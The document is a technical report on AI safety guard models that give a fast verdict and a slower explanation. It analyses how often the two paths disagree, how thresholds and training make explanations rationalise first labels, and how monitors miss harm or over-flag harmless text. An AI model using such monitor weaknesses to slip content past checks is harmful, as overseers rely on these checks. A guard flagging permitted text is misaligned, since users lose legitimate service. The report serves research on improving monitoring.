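# When a fast safety verdict and its slower explanation disagree

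## Safety checks with a fast path and a slow path

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents rarely rely on the main model alone to refuse harmful requests. Many add a separate check, often another language model called a guard model, which judges whether a prompt, an answer or a proposed action breaks a safety policy. Meta's Llama Guard established this approach in 2023, and OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Ant Group have since released their own guard models.

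Early guards returned only a label. Many guards from 2025 and 2026 can also write out reasons. Because writing takes time, developers have split the work into two paths. The fast path gives a verdict without written reasoning, from one token (a word or piece of a word) or a single pass through the model. The slow path writes reasoning or an explanation, and may also give its own verdict. The two paths are not guaranteed to agree. The label may be "safe" while the accompanying text describes a violation, or a second verdict reached after reasoning may reverse the first.

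### What a guard model reads and returns

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the documentation for a small guard released in November 2025, describes a typical interface. The guard takes one block of text containing the user's prompt, the assistant's answer, and the policy. The policy can be a standard list of harm categories or a rule that the operator writes, such as a ban on financial advice. The guard returns one label for the prompt and another for the answer. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught and the assistant refuses; the guard labels the prompt harmful and the answer unharmful. Operators use the prompt label to screen requests before they reach the main model, and the answer label to screen what the main model has written. In this example, an operator screening answers would let the refusal through.

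Other guards vary the scheme slightly. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a third label for whether the assistant refused, so it maps a prompt and an answer to three yes-or-no labels. Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026), which also handles images, takes the policy, a list of active rules, as an input separate from the content. It returns a safe or unsafe label, the rule that the content breaks, and, if the operator wants it, the reasoning.

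A verdict is right or wrong only relative to a policy. A question about buying herbicide is generally harmless, but it is a violation on a shopping site that bans pesticides. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team complains that a bare safe-or-unsafe label can be interpreted inconsistently across policies. The team also complains that guards that need the complete answer can't check it while it is still streaming to the user.

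### From a token's probability to a decision

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a guard's output starts with the label, the probability of that label token can serve as a score. It costs nothing extra, since the model has to compute it anyway. SingGuard's developers normalise the score over the two possible labels:

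score(unsafe) = p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.48 and "safe" 0.12, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens. The score for "unsafe" is its share of the probability on the two labels, which is 0.48 / 0.60, or 0.8. We can take this to mean that 80 per cent of inputs with this score are harmful only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes and found that they match.

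The guard flags every case that scores at or above a threshold and passes the rest. Four measures describe the result. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An invented example with 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, shows how these measures change.

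| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged, of 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, of 900 | 45 | 9 |
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Precision | 67% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The higher threshold gives a better F1 score but lets through 25 harmful prompts, compared with 10 at the lower threshold. Whether the better score justifies missing 15 more harmful prompts depends on the requests they contain.

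Precision and F1 also depend on how common harmful prompts are. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, the same guard at the 0.5 threshold would still have a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, but its precision would drop to about 15 per cent. Harmful cases are usually far more common in safety benchmarks than in ordinary traffic, so operators can infer little from a good benchmark F1 about how many false alarms they will see.

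Published results show the same tension. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest Qwen3Guard model on harmful requests under a strict and a loose mapping of its labels. Switching from the strict mapping to the loose one lowered recall from 95 to 78 per cent but raised F1 from 76 to 84. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.77 for two models on two tests of following custom rules. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B had a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.99, so it missed more than a third of the violations but raised almost no false alarms. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3-32B, which reasoned before it answered, had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.64, so it caught nearly all the violations, but more than a third of its alarms were false. For this reason, some developers plot the two kinds of error separately. The model card for *DARWIN-Guard*,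 for example, plots recall on harmful cases against the share of harmless cases that pass.

### Five ways to arrange the two paths

A verdict-first guard outputs its label before any reasoning. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard works this way, and so does ThinkGuard (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which is built on Llama Guard 3. ThinkGuard's output has two rounds. The model first predicts a label from the prompt and the answer, then names the violated categories, and finally writes a critique, which is a short explanation of the label. Wen and colleagues define the critique as the most probable text given the prompt, the answer, the label and the categories. The label is therefore an input to the explanation, and an operator who wants only the verdict can stop after the first round. Training on critiques may well have improved the model's labels, but the critique written after a given label cannot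 change that label.

GuardReasoner reverses the order, writing out its reasoning in steps before it gives its three labels, so the labels depend on the reasoning. To teach it this format, Liu, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasoning for about 127,000 labelled examples, some 460,000 steps in all. Since the guard gives no verdict until it finishes reasoning, anyone who wants a fast verdict for comparison must get it from another model or force this one to answer early.

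Some guards let the operator turn reasoning on or off, which NVIDIA's model does through an instruction at the end of the prompt. The model returns only labels when reasoning is off, and writes a one-sentence rationale before the labels when it is on. An operator who wants both verdicts has to run the model twice. SingGuard has three modes. Its fast mode gives a label and the broken rule. Its slow mode also opens with a label, then marks each active rule in turn as hit, not hit or not applicable, and ends with a reviewed answer. A single slow-mode output thus contains both a first verdict and a reviewed one, which makes SingGuard unusually convenient for studying disagreement. The hybrid mode computes the normalised score of the opening label and stops there if the score reaches a threshold; otherwise it continues in the slow format. The model card *SingGuard 8b* calls this first-token routing.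 It saves time on easy cases, but a wrong label that reaches the threshold is not reviewed.

A cascade splits the work into separate calls, often to different models. A fast check runs on every case and passes only some to a slower one. This can save a lot of time. If the fast check takes 34 milliseconds and sends one case in twenty to a slower check that takes 800, the average is 74 milliseconds per case. But if the fast check forwards only what it flags, a harmful case it misses never reaches the slower check, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed that of its first stage. Designers therefore have reason to set the first threshold low and let the slower check clear the false alarms.

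The most recent of the five arrangements, RealGuard by Liu, Li and colleagues, does its reasoning without words. It takes the model's last hidden state (the list of numbers inside the network from which it would normally pick the next token) and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this up to six times, stopping early if the probability of an end-of-reasoning marker passes 0.7, and then writes its labels. The eight-billion-parameter version averaged 1.6 of these silent steps across the benchmarks, while GuardReasoner at the same size wrote about 269 tokens of reasoning. Nobody can read a hidden state, so a separate small model writes an explanation when an auditor asks for one.

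These designs differ in what the slow path returns. In their normal order, YuFeng-XGuard and ThinkGuard add an explanation but no second label. SingGuard's slow mode adds a second label, as does a cascade whose later stage gives its own verdict.

### One prompt through YuFeng-XGuard

YuFeng-XGuard receives a fixed instruction that lists 29 short codes. One code, "sec", stands for safe, and the other 28 stand for risk categories, such as "dw" for dangerous weapons and "mc" for malicious code. The operator can add rules, and the text to judge comes last. The guard must write the single most relevant code and, on the next line, a brief justification. Each code is one token, so the first token the guard writes is already the verdict, which makes the fast path about as short as possible.

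The developers' model card, *YuFeng-XGuard-Reason*, uses the question "How can I make a bomb?" as its example. The software has the model generate one token. The model assigns a probability of 0.9987 to the code for dangerous weapons, 0.0006 to physical health and 0.0005 to violent terrorism. Under the rule in the paper by Lin and colleagues, text counts as unsafe if the probability of the predicted risk category is at least the threshold for that category, and as safe otherwise. Their tests used thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for answers throughout, but an operator can set a different one for each category, such as a strict threshold for weapons and a lenient one for financial advice. Since 0.9987 is above 0.5, the prompt counts as unsafe, and the service can block it before the model writes any explanation.

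If a moderator wants reasons, the guard continues the same generation past the code. The model card demonstrates this by raising the limit from one token to 200. The input this time is the bomb question together with an assistant's refusal, which scores 0.9999 for safe. After the code, the guard generates an explanation that the user asked for instructions to build an explosive device but the assistant clearly refused. The explanation is generated with the code already in place, so the decision does not wait for it. The card's demonstration code also has an option to reverse the order, generating the reasoning first and taking the score from near the end of the output.

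Most real inputs are less clear-cut, so the choice of threshold matters more. In another example on the card, the operator widens the weapons category so that any mention of bombs is a violation, even when the assistant refuses. The same refusal now scores 0.681 for dangerous weapons and 0.1722 for safe. Weapons is the model's first choice, and the operator's rule supports it. The guard would flag the refusal at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.8, the value that Lin and colleagues used for answers, it would pass the refusal, against the operator's rule. An explanation generated at that point would follow the weapons code and would most likely justify the category that the threshold had rejected. A mismatch between a decision and its explanation can therefore come from the threshold setting rather than the model's reasoning.

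The score also shows how uncertain the verdict was, which a moderator might not learn from the explanation alone. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the guard checks a sympathetic remark about an armed group against a policy that forbids only explicit glorification of terrorist leaders. The verdict is safe, with a probability of 0.45, so more than half of the probability is on other tokens. The explanation states that the passage may imply sympathy but is safe under the revised rules, with no reservation about the verdict.

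### What the explanation costs

Guards have two paths mainly because generating text is slow. A model processes its whole input in one parallel pass but generates its output token by token, so a one-token verdict takes little longer than processing the input. Liu, Li and colleagues measured the difference between the two paths as time per input, using batches of eight.

| Guard | Order | Time to the label | Extra time for an explanation | Tokens of reasoning or explanation |
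|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | label only | 29 ms | – | – |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | verdict-first | 34 ms | 1,159 ms | 235 |
| ThinkGuard-8B | verdict-first | 38 ms | 1,453 ms | 433 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | reasoning-first | 792 ms | included | 269 |
| RealGuard-8B | hidden-state reasoning | 57 ms | 245 ms | 122 |

YuFeng-XGuard's explanation takes about 34 times as long as its verdict, and ThinkGuard's about 39 times. GuardReasoner has no fast option because it gives its label only after reasoning. These timings come from a competing guard's developers, who promote it for its speed. They don't reliably rank the slow paths, since GuardReasoner generated more text than YuFeng-XGuard in less time, which suggests that software and settings affected the results. But those effects are too small to account for the difference in time between generating one token and generating a few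 hundred.

Few chatbot users would notice a 34-millisecond delay before an answer begins, but most would notice an extra second on every turn, and checking both the prompt and the answer doubles the delay. The SingGuard paper argues that the extra second often adds little, because a direct judgment is already reliable for most high-volume moderation, where the policy is stable and the input unambiguous. It recommends saving slow deliberation for cases in which an operator's new rule may change the expected label, the correct label conflicts with the guard's default categories, or the risk is only implied.

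In practice, a service blocks or passes most text based on a single token, and someone reads the explanation later, if at all. How much this matters depends on how often the two paths disagree and on whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it states the factors that produced the verdict, or merely plausible to the reader. When the paths give different labels, the operator has to decide which label to act on, and a human overseer has to decide how seriously to take the disagreement as a warning.

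## What counts as a disagreement, and how often it happens

A guard's fast verdict and its slower explanation can disagree in several ways, with different causes. An operator can learn little about one kind of disagreement from the published rate of another, so each kind needs its own definition before any rates can be interpreted.

### Five kinds of disagreement

A label disagreement occurs when the first verdict and the reviewed verdict differ on the same input. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, recorded one as it developed. They asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about whether a message was safe. After each token of reasoning, they cut the text off, made the model answer, and noted the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability started at 9 per cent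 and finished at 99. The model would have passed the message if it had answered at once, but it wrongly flagged it after reasoning.

A guard such as ThinkGuard can't show a label disagreement in normal use, because that requires two labels. It can still produce a contradicting explanation, meaning one that supports a different label from the one it accompanies. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from outside content safety, in which models that read both images and text judged whether a picture conveyed a message persuasively. For the message "Do not place flammable items near the gas stove", a model wrote that the image "effectively conveys the message by showing a potential hazard", and then answered no, as the human raters had. The equivalent in a guard would be the label "safe" above a paragraph describing how the text helps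 someone to pick a lock. To count such cases, a person or another model has to decide which label each explanation supports, so the count depends partly on that judgment.

The paths can also agree on the label but differ on the reason. Imagine a comment that insults a colleague and mocks her religion. The fast path returns "unsafe" with the category personal abuse, while the explanation discusses only religious hatred. A tally of labels would count this as an agreement, but the difference matters to a service that sends the two categories to different teams. A model can also give the correct label while naming the wrong target or misreading the author's stance. *VARM-Bench* (2026), a test of moderation for abusive speech in Chinese, therefore requires the reasoning to state six items, including the target, the stance and the category, in a form that lets a program score each one separately.

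*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between decision consistency (models give the same label) and judgment consistency (they rely on similar policy rules). Two of its models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, often labelled adult content differently, with gemma4 choosing sexual or figurative where qwen3.5 chose porn. They also disagreed about whether some content was a problem, with gemma4 labelling it rude and qwen3.5 often labelling it safe. When the labels matched, the models cited similar rules overall. But this only compares how often each model cited each rule, and two models could cite every rule equally often while citing different rules for any given image.

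Running a guard twice on the same prompt can produce different reasoning and sometimes a different verdict, because models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates. For example, if a guard reasons its way to "unsafe" nine times in ten on a borderline question about mixing cleaning products, two runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. An operator who compares a fast verdict with a single reasoned one will therefore see some disagreements that would disappear on a second run. The fast path mostly avoids this problem, because the software can read the label's probability directly instead of choosing a label at random.

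Threshold disagreement arises from the threshold rule that *YuFeng-XGuard* applies to its first token, without a second assessment. For example, if that token is the code for dangerous weapons, with a probability of 0.6, and the threshold is 0.8, the decision is "safe", but an explanation continued from the token would support the weapons label.

The same rule considers only the top category, so it can pass a text even when most of the probability is on risk categories. For example, if the guard assigns 0.45 to dangerous weapons, 0.35 to violent terrorism and 0.20 to safe, the text passes at a threshold of 0.5, although the two risk categories total 0.80.

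A guard with only two labels avoids threshold disagreement if the threshold is 0.5, because the decision then always matches the more probable label. With a threshold of 0.8, every message with an unsafe score between 0.5 and 0.8 gets a "safe" decision and an explanation for "unsafe". The designer of a cascade might instead choose a threshold of 0.2 to miss fewer unsafe messages. The service then flags messages that score between 0.2 and 0.5, but the explanations support letting them through. Operators can count both kinds of disagreement from stored scores without generating any explanations.

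Guards with a middle label have the same difficulty in another form. In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a guard that checks the reasoning AI models write before they answer. One of its three levels, "potentially harmful", is for text that hints at a harmful method without the details needed to carry it out. The operator decides whether that level counts as unsafe. Under a permissive setting, the service would pass such text and attach an analysis of its risk. The choice can affect many cases. Qwen3Guard's loose mapping only removes flags, so the drop in recall described earlier means that 17 in every 100 harmful requests changed label without any change in what the model wrote.

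### The arithmetic of two verdicts

For label disagreement, simple arithmetic connects the disagreement rate to accuracy. Assume that every input is either harmful or harmless and that each path gives one of two labels. Call the fast path's accuracy *a*, the slow path's accuracy *b* and the disagreement rate *d*. When two binary verdicts differ, exactly one of them is right. Let *s* be the share of all inputs on which only the slow path is right, and *f* the share on which only the fast path is right. Then:

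s + f = d

s − f = b − a

The second line holds because inputs that both paths get right add equally to both accuracies and cancel out. Solving the pair gives:

s = (d + b − a) / 2

f = (d + a − b) / 2

Dividing *s* by *d* gives the share of disagreements in which the slow path is right, (d + b − a) / (2d). The share of inputs that both paths get wrong is 1 − (a + b + d) / 2.

None of these shares can be negative, which limits *d*. It must be at least |a − b|, because a gap in accuracy can only come from inputs on which the verdicts differ. It can be at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), the two paths' combined error rate, because each disagreement contains one error.

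If a fast path is right on 92 per cent of inputs and a slow path on 93 per cent, the two could disagree on between 1 and 15 per cent of inputs.

| Disagreement rate | Both right | Only slow right | Only fast right | Both wrong | Slow path's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 1% | 0% | 7% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 55% |
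| 15% | 85% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 53% |

In an example with 1,000 inputs and a disagreement rate of 5 per cent, the two paths disagree on 50 inputs. The slow path is right on 30 of them and the fast path on 20. An operator who always follows the slow path therefore reverses 50 fast verdicts for a net gain of ten correct ones. Both paths are wrong on another 50 inputs, and the operator can't identify these from the log.

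If one path is wrong on 8 per cent of inputs and the other on 7 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 14 per cent of inputs (0.92 × 0.07 + 0.08 × 0.93) and both be wrong on only about 0.6 per cent. A disagreement rate of 5 per cent would mean that the paths mostly fail on the same inputs, which would not be surprising when both run on the same model.

Two paths can have equal scores and still disagree often. If *a* and *b* are equal, then *s* and *f* are equal, and every error that reasoning corrects is offset by a new one. Two paths that are each right 90 per cent of the time might never disagree, or might disagree on a fifth of all inputs, and their benchmark scores would be the same either way.

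Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, provides a real pair of nearly equal scores. Na trained the same small Llama model on the same data in two ways, once to write reasoning before its labels and once to write the labels alone. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na takes this as evidence that reasoning did not improve accuracy, which is fair. But it doesn't tell us how many labels differed between the two models. If the scores were accuracies, the answer could be anywhere from less than 0.1 per cent to 37 per cent. (They are F1 scores, which leave out the harmless cases that a guard correctly passes, so even those limits are only illustrative.)

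With more than two labels, the paths can differ and both be wrong, so the slow path is right in a smaller share of disagreements than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's labels are correct. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that when public training data was relabelled under a single taxonomy, some samples flipped between safe and unsafe, which it attributes to the sources' differing safety standards. Inconsistent samples, about 10 per cent of the data, were removed. On data like this, "only the slow path was right" may just mean that the slow path happened to follow the dataset's policy.

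### What published scores imply

Few papers count the labels that change when a moderation model reasons first instead of answering at once. Papers that test both modes usually give a score for each, but two modes can score alike and still disagree on individual cases. When a paper reports recall for both modes, those figures put some limits on how many labels changed among the harmful cases, because recall is accuracy on those cases.

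*YuFeng-XGuard* includes suitable figures for Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off. They come from the two tests of custom rules mentioned earlier. One adds new rules for an online shop, and the other widens or narrows existing risk categories. The last column below follows from the recall figures and covers only real violations.

| Test | Model | Recall, reasoning off | Recall, reasoning on | Possible disagreement on violations |
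|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shop rules | Qwen3-8B | 32% | 86% | 54–82% |
| New shop rules | Qwen3-32B | 72% | 91% | 19–37% |
| Changed categories | Qwen3-8B | 4% | 96% | 92–100% |
| Changed categories | Qwen3-32B | 95% | 96% | 1–9% |

On the test with changed categories, the smaller model's two modes gave different labels for at least 92 per cent of violations, while the larger model's modes differed on at most 9 per cent. The rate of disagreement can therefore depend heavily on the model. Both tests ask the model to apply a rule it has just been given, and reasoning is likely to matter more there than on plainly harmful prompts. The figures are probably a poor guide to how often the modes disagree in ordinary moderation traffic.

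Some of the flips turned correct verdicts into wrong ones. Going by the published precision, the smaller model's false alarms on the test with changed categories rose from about 0.04 to 0.75 for every real violation when reasoning was turned on. The model flagged very few texts without reasoning but many with it, including many that the rules allowed.

Thresholds can widen the gap between modes. Chegini and colleagues trained a guard on GuardReasoner's data, then set thresholds so that it flagged no more than 1 per cent of harmless cases. Average recall was 40.0 per cent without reasoning and 13.8 per cent with it, so the two modes must disagree on at least 26 per cent of harmful cases. An operator who measured disagreement at the default threshold would have to measure it again after tightening the threshold.

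### Direct counts of changed verdicts

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) comes closest to a large direct count, although it studied whether models themselves refuse or comply with a request, rather than how a guard labels it. Four open models each answered 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, 32 times with thinking on and 32 times with thinking off. Four guard models classified each answer as a refusal or not, and the majority of each set of 32 answers determined the prompt's label. Thinking changed the label for between 3 and 30 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

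A majority label is a coarse measure. A prompt counts as a flip if the model refused it 15 times out of 32 without thinking and 18 times with thinking, but not if refusals rose from 18 to 32, which is a much larger change in behaviour. Ri and colleagues also tried looser measures of whether thinking helped, and reached the same conclusion. The larger problem for this report is that refusing is a different task from judging. A model deciding whether to help is also choosing what to write, while a guard only has to classify existing text. The range of 3 to 30 per cent suggests that flips are usually a minority, but it doesn't measure a guard's disagreement rate.

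The best-known figure for guards proper is much lower. Na sampled a guard's reasoning again and found that the majority verdict changed on only 5.08 per cent of inputs. Na concludes that the reasoning guard "largely *justifies* a first-glance verdict" and rarely overturns it. Na is mainly arguing for LeanGuard, a small guard that returns labels without reasoning, and uses the flip rate as part of the argument against guards that reason.

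The measurement doesn't quite support that wording. Sampling the reasoning again compares one reasoned verdict with another, whereas a first-glance verdict is what the guard would answer with no reasoning. If a guard would immediately answer "safe" to a certain prompt but reasons its way to "unsafe" every time, re-sampling would show no changes, while a comparison with the immediate answer would show a disagreement every time. The 5.08 per cent is therefore a good measure of how stable the reasoned verdict is, but only indirect evidence of how often it differs from the first-glance verdict.

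Voting also reduces variation between runs. The guard described earlier, which reached "unsafe" nine times in ten, would disagree with itself on 18 per cent of pairs of runs, but a majority vote of five runs would be "safe" less than 1 per cent of the time. Na describes a vote over K samples without giving K, so we can't convert the result into a rate for single runs. A service that runs its slow path once per message should expect more variation than the majority-vote figure indicates.

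Another reservation is that Na's reasoning guards are small, at 1.24 and 3 billion parameters, and models of that size may not be able to do much with their own reasoning. The Qwen3 results above show that the effect of reasoning can vary strongly with size, although there the smaller model's verdicts changed most.

Na also has evidence from inside the network. As the guard wrote its reasoning, Na recorded its hidden state, the network's internal numbers, at an early, a middle and a late token. Na trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the verdict from the late state, then applied it to the earlier states. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both the early and late tokens. Na infers that the verdict was fixed before the guard wrote its reasoning.

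That is one plausible reading, but the probe shows only that information about the eventual verdict is present early on. Na did not alter the early state, or force different reasoning onto the guard, to see whether the verdict would change, so whether the early state fixes the verdict remains untested. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the verdict, such as a violent topic. A confidence of 0.67 is hardly decisive. And if that figure is an average over many inputs, it could stay flat while confidence on individual inputs rose and fell, much as equal accuracies can hide flips.

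Chegini and colleagues came closer to measuring this kind of disagreement, because they made the model answer at each point in its reasoning. In harmless cases that the model ended up flagging, the average probability of "unsafe" rose steadily as the reasoning went on. They selected cases that ended in a false alarm, so we can't infer how often the verdict shifts this way, but in some cases it was still shifting well after the reasoning had begun.

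*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that making the policy instructions more or less detailed changed 4 to 5 per cent of a model's predictions, about as many as re-sampling changed in Na's guard. The models and the task differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, an operator who finds a 5 per cent disagreement between two paths should first check that both received the same policy in the same words.

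Changing the model can matter more than either. To label their training data, Li and colleagues had three large models from different developers analyse each piece of reasoning step by step and assign it one of the three harm levels. All three models reasoned under the same instructions, yet they failed to agree on about 3,000 of the 7,000 items. Ordinary traffic would likely produce fewer disagreements, because the middle level probably accounts for many of them and Li and colleagues had balanced the sample across harm levels. When a cascade sends a case from a small guard to a different, larger model and the label changes, the change may be due entirely to the switch of model and not to the reasoning.

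### How often explanations contradict their labels

Counts of contradicting explanations are even harder to find for moderation models. The most detailed figures come from the persuasion study by Lee and colleagues, in which models wrote a rationale and then answered yes or no to whether an image was persuasive. GPT-5 read each rationale without the answer and judged whether it supported a yes. The pair counted as inconsistent if GPT-5's judgment differed from the model's answer. GPT-5's judgments had a balanced accuracy of 99.6 per cent against those of human annotators, but this check used rationales from larger models, which may be tidier than those in the main experiment.

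Training made a large difference. Four models without extra training wrote rationales consistent with their answers 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Models rewarded only for correct final answers averaged 91.8 per cent, and models trained on rationales written to fit the correct label reached 99.1 per cent. Across all models and methods, between 0.3 and about 16 per cent of rationales failed to support the answer. Guard developers also tend to train on explanations that match the labels, as Li and colleagues did, so contradictions should be uncommon in a finished guard. A low rate would then reflect the training, and wouldn't by itself show that the explanation gives the real reasons for the verdict.

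Models trained only to give labels did worse when asked for reasons. Gemma's rationales matched its answers 81 per cent of the time, and LLaVA gave no rationale in 86 per cent of cases. An operator who asks a guard trained only on labels to explain its verdicts may see the same problems.

In the persuasion study, the label was usually correct even when the explanation contradicted it. Lee and colleagues examined 21 inconsistent outputs from the method that rewarded only correct final answers, and 17 of the final answers were correct. Since there were only two possible answers, GPT-5 read the rationale as supporting the correct one in only the other four cases. Reversing every contradicted answer would have fixed four errors and introduced 17.

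The sample is small, so the 95 per cent interval around the 81 per cent figure runs from roughly 60 to 92. The training method also made this result more likely, because it rewarded the answer regardless of whether the rationale fitted. GPT-5 had to reply yes or no, so a muddled rationale could count as a contradiction without supporting the opposite answer. Judging whether a poster is persuasive is also very different from judging whether a message is dangerous, and the rationales came before the answers, whereas a verdict-first guard writes them afterwards. I would not apply the 81 per cent figure to guards. The study does establish that a model can give a correct label with an explanation for the wrong one, and that this can happen in most of its contradictions.

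The closest evidence from safety moderation is about whether explanations give the right reasons, not whether they contradict the verdict. Li and colleagues had human reviewers read their guard's analyses of 200 pieces of AI reasoning, 120 of them risky. The analysis identified the evidence that made the text risky in 107 of the 120 risky cases (89.2 per cent) and missed it in the other 13. The guard may also have mislabelled some of those 13, so at most about 11 per cent of the risky cases had a correct label but the wrong reason. The reviewers found no invented risks in the 80 safe cases.

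Developers could publish better figures with little effort. With SingGuard's slow mode, they could count label disagreements using only a script and an existing benchmark. Counting explanations that contradict the verdict would require a second model to read the text and a person to check a sample.

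## Why a later explanation tends to side with the first verdict

When a guard's explanations rarely contradict its verdicts, the verdicts may be good, or the explanations may follow whatever label comes before them. The second possibility is serious because of anchoring, the tendency of reasoning to support a verdict that has already been written. Anchoring comes partly from the way language models generate text and partly from the examples developers use to train guards.

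### How an opening label steers the text after it

Once a guard has written "unsafe", it computes the probability of every later token from that word as well as from the policy and the message. Suppose a user asks which common medicines are dangerous together. A likely next sentence after "unsafe" is that the answer could help someone poison a relative, while a likely one after "safe" is that people ask this to avoid accidents. Both sentences fit the question, and the label makes one more likely than the other. The guard could still write "on reflection, this is harmless" after "unsafe", but that continuation gets a low probability because texts that open with a verdict seldom reverse it.

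The written verdict is also the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent. The internal state that produced the verdict is still available when the model generates the explanation, so information about its uncertainty isn't necessarily lost, but the model has to learn to use it.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how seeing its first answer affects whether a model changes it. In the main experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and could change its answer on a second turn. On that turn it saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place, along with advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was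 hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. With the answer visible, Gemma changed it only when the advice opposed it, and did so in about 39 per cent of those cases.

A verdict-first guard most resembles the condition with a visible answer and blank advice, because the guard receives no new information between the label and the explanation. It may still sometimes revise its verdict, since writing a few hundred tokens gives it more chance to notice a mistake than a model has when recalling a latitude. The hidden-answer condition also includes changes due to chance. The experiment shows that a model is less likely to change its answer when that answer is visible, but it doesn't show that the prevented changes would have been improvements.

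A verdict and an explanation that come from the same model can also agree without any anchoring, because they tend to share the same mistakes. Hiding the verdict from the model while it writes the explanation removes anchoring but leaves these shared mistakes.

### What verdict-first training rewards

YuFeng-XGuard's training examples each contain an input, a label and an explanation, in that order. Training adjusts the model to increase this sum:

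log P(label | input) + log P(explanation | label, input)

The first term increases when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct label. The second increases when the model assigns a higher probability to the reference explanation, given the correct label. For a question about building a bomb, the model learns to write the code for weapons after the question, and then to explain the danger with both the question and the code in front of it.

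The training objective rewards only explanations that justify the label, and it has no term for what the model should write after a wrong code. If the trained guard opens with the code for "safe" on a disguised version of the same question, its training did not cover this case. The closest thing it has learned is to give reasons why a text is safe.

*YuFeng-XGuard* nevertheless argues that this training makes the model's decisions more robust, because learning to explain "its own classification" implicitly guides the model towards labels it can justify coherently. The formula supports only a weaker version of this claim. During supervised training, the explanation follows the reference label, not the model's own choice, so the second term does not penalise the model for preferring a label it would struggle to justify. Any benefit has to come through the weights that both tasks share. For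 example, a model that learns to point out a request for exact quantities may become better at noticing such requests when it chooses the label.

ThinkGuard is a test of that idea because its training has the same two parts, a loss for the label and a loss for the critique given the label. Wen and colleagues compared it with a version of Llama Guard 3 that they trained on labels alone.

| Test set | F1, labels only | F1, labels and critiques |
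|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (source of the training data) | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 |

Critiques helped considerably on two unfamiliar datasets, made almost no difference on the third and slightly reduced performance on the familiar one. This is reasonable evidence that learning to justify labels can help a guard generalise. Na's guards scored nearly the same with and without reasoning, which is evidence against a general benefit, although they wrote their reasoning before the label.

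The weighting of the two tasks may explain some of the conflict. An explanation of 235 tokens contributes 235 terms to YuFeng-XGuard's summed loss, while the label contributes one. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, argue that long reasoning therefore outweighs the label. They averaged the loss separately within each part of the output and gave the label ten times the weight of the reasoning. For a guard that wrote a simple line of reasoning before the label, this raised the score in 17 of 18 comparisons. Whether explanations improve labels thus seems to depend a good deal on how much weight the explanations get in training.

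### Training examples without second thoughts

Wen and colleagues produced ThinkGuard's critiques by giving two large models the BeaverTails conversations with their reference labels and asking them to explain each label. Islam and colleagues object that this teaches a guard to support a predetermined decision instead of weighing both readings. The method is also risky when a reference label is wrong, because a capable model can write a convincing case for the mistake.

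Other developers constrain the reasoning less and filter it afterwards. For YuFeng-XGuard, one model wrote a label and a rationale, and a stronger model checked them for accuracy and coherence. SingGuard's developers applied two checks to their reasoning examples. First, the opening label, the rule-by-rule reasoning and the evidence had to be consistent with one another, and examples that failed were retried. Then the final answer had to match the reference label exactly.

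An example that opened with "safe", found a broken rule and ended with "unsafe" would fail the first of these checks, although catching such errors is the purpose of a review. Each filter is sensible by itself, because it is meant to keep muddled reasoning out of the guard's training data. But after filtering, the final answer almost always has the same polarity (safe or unsafe) as the opening label. A model can then predict that polarity by copying the first token, without checking any rules. The *SingGuard* paper notes that supervised training can make the first judgment "overly sticky", so that the later reasoning only rationalises it.

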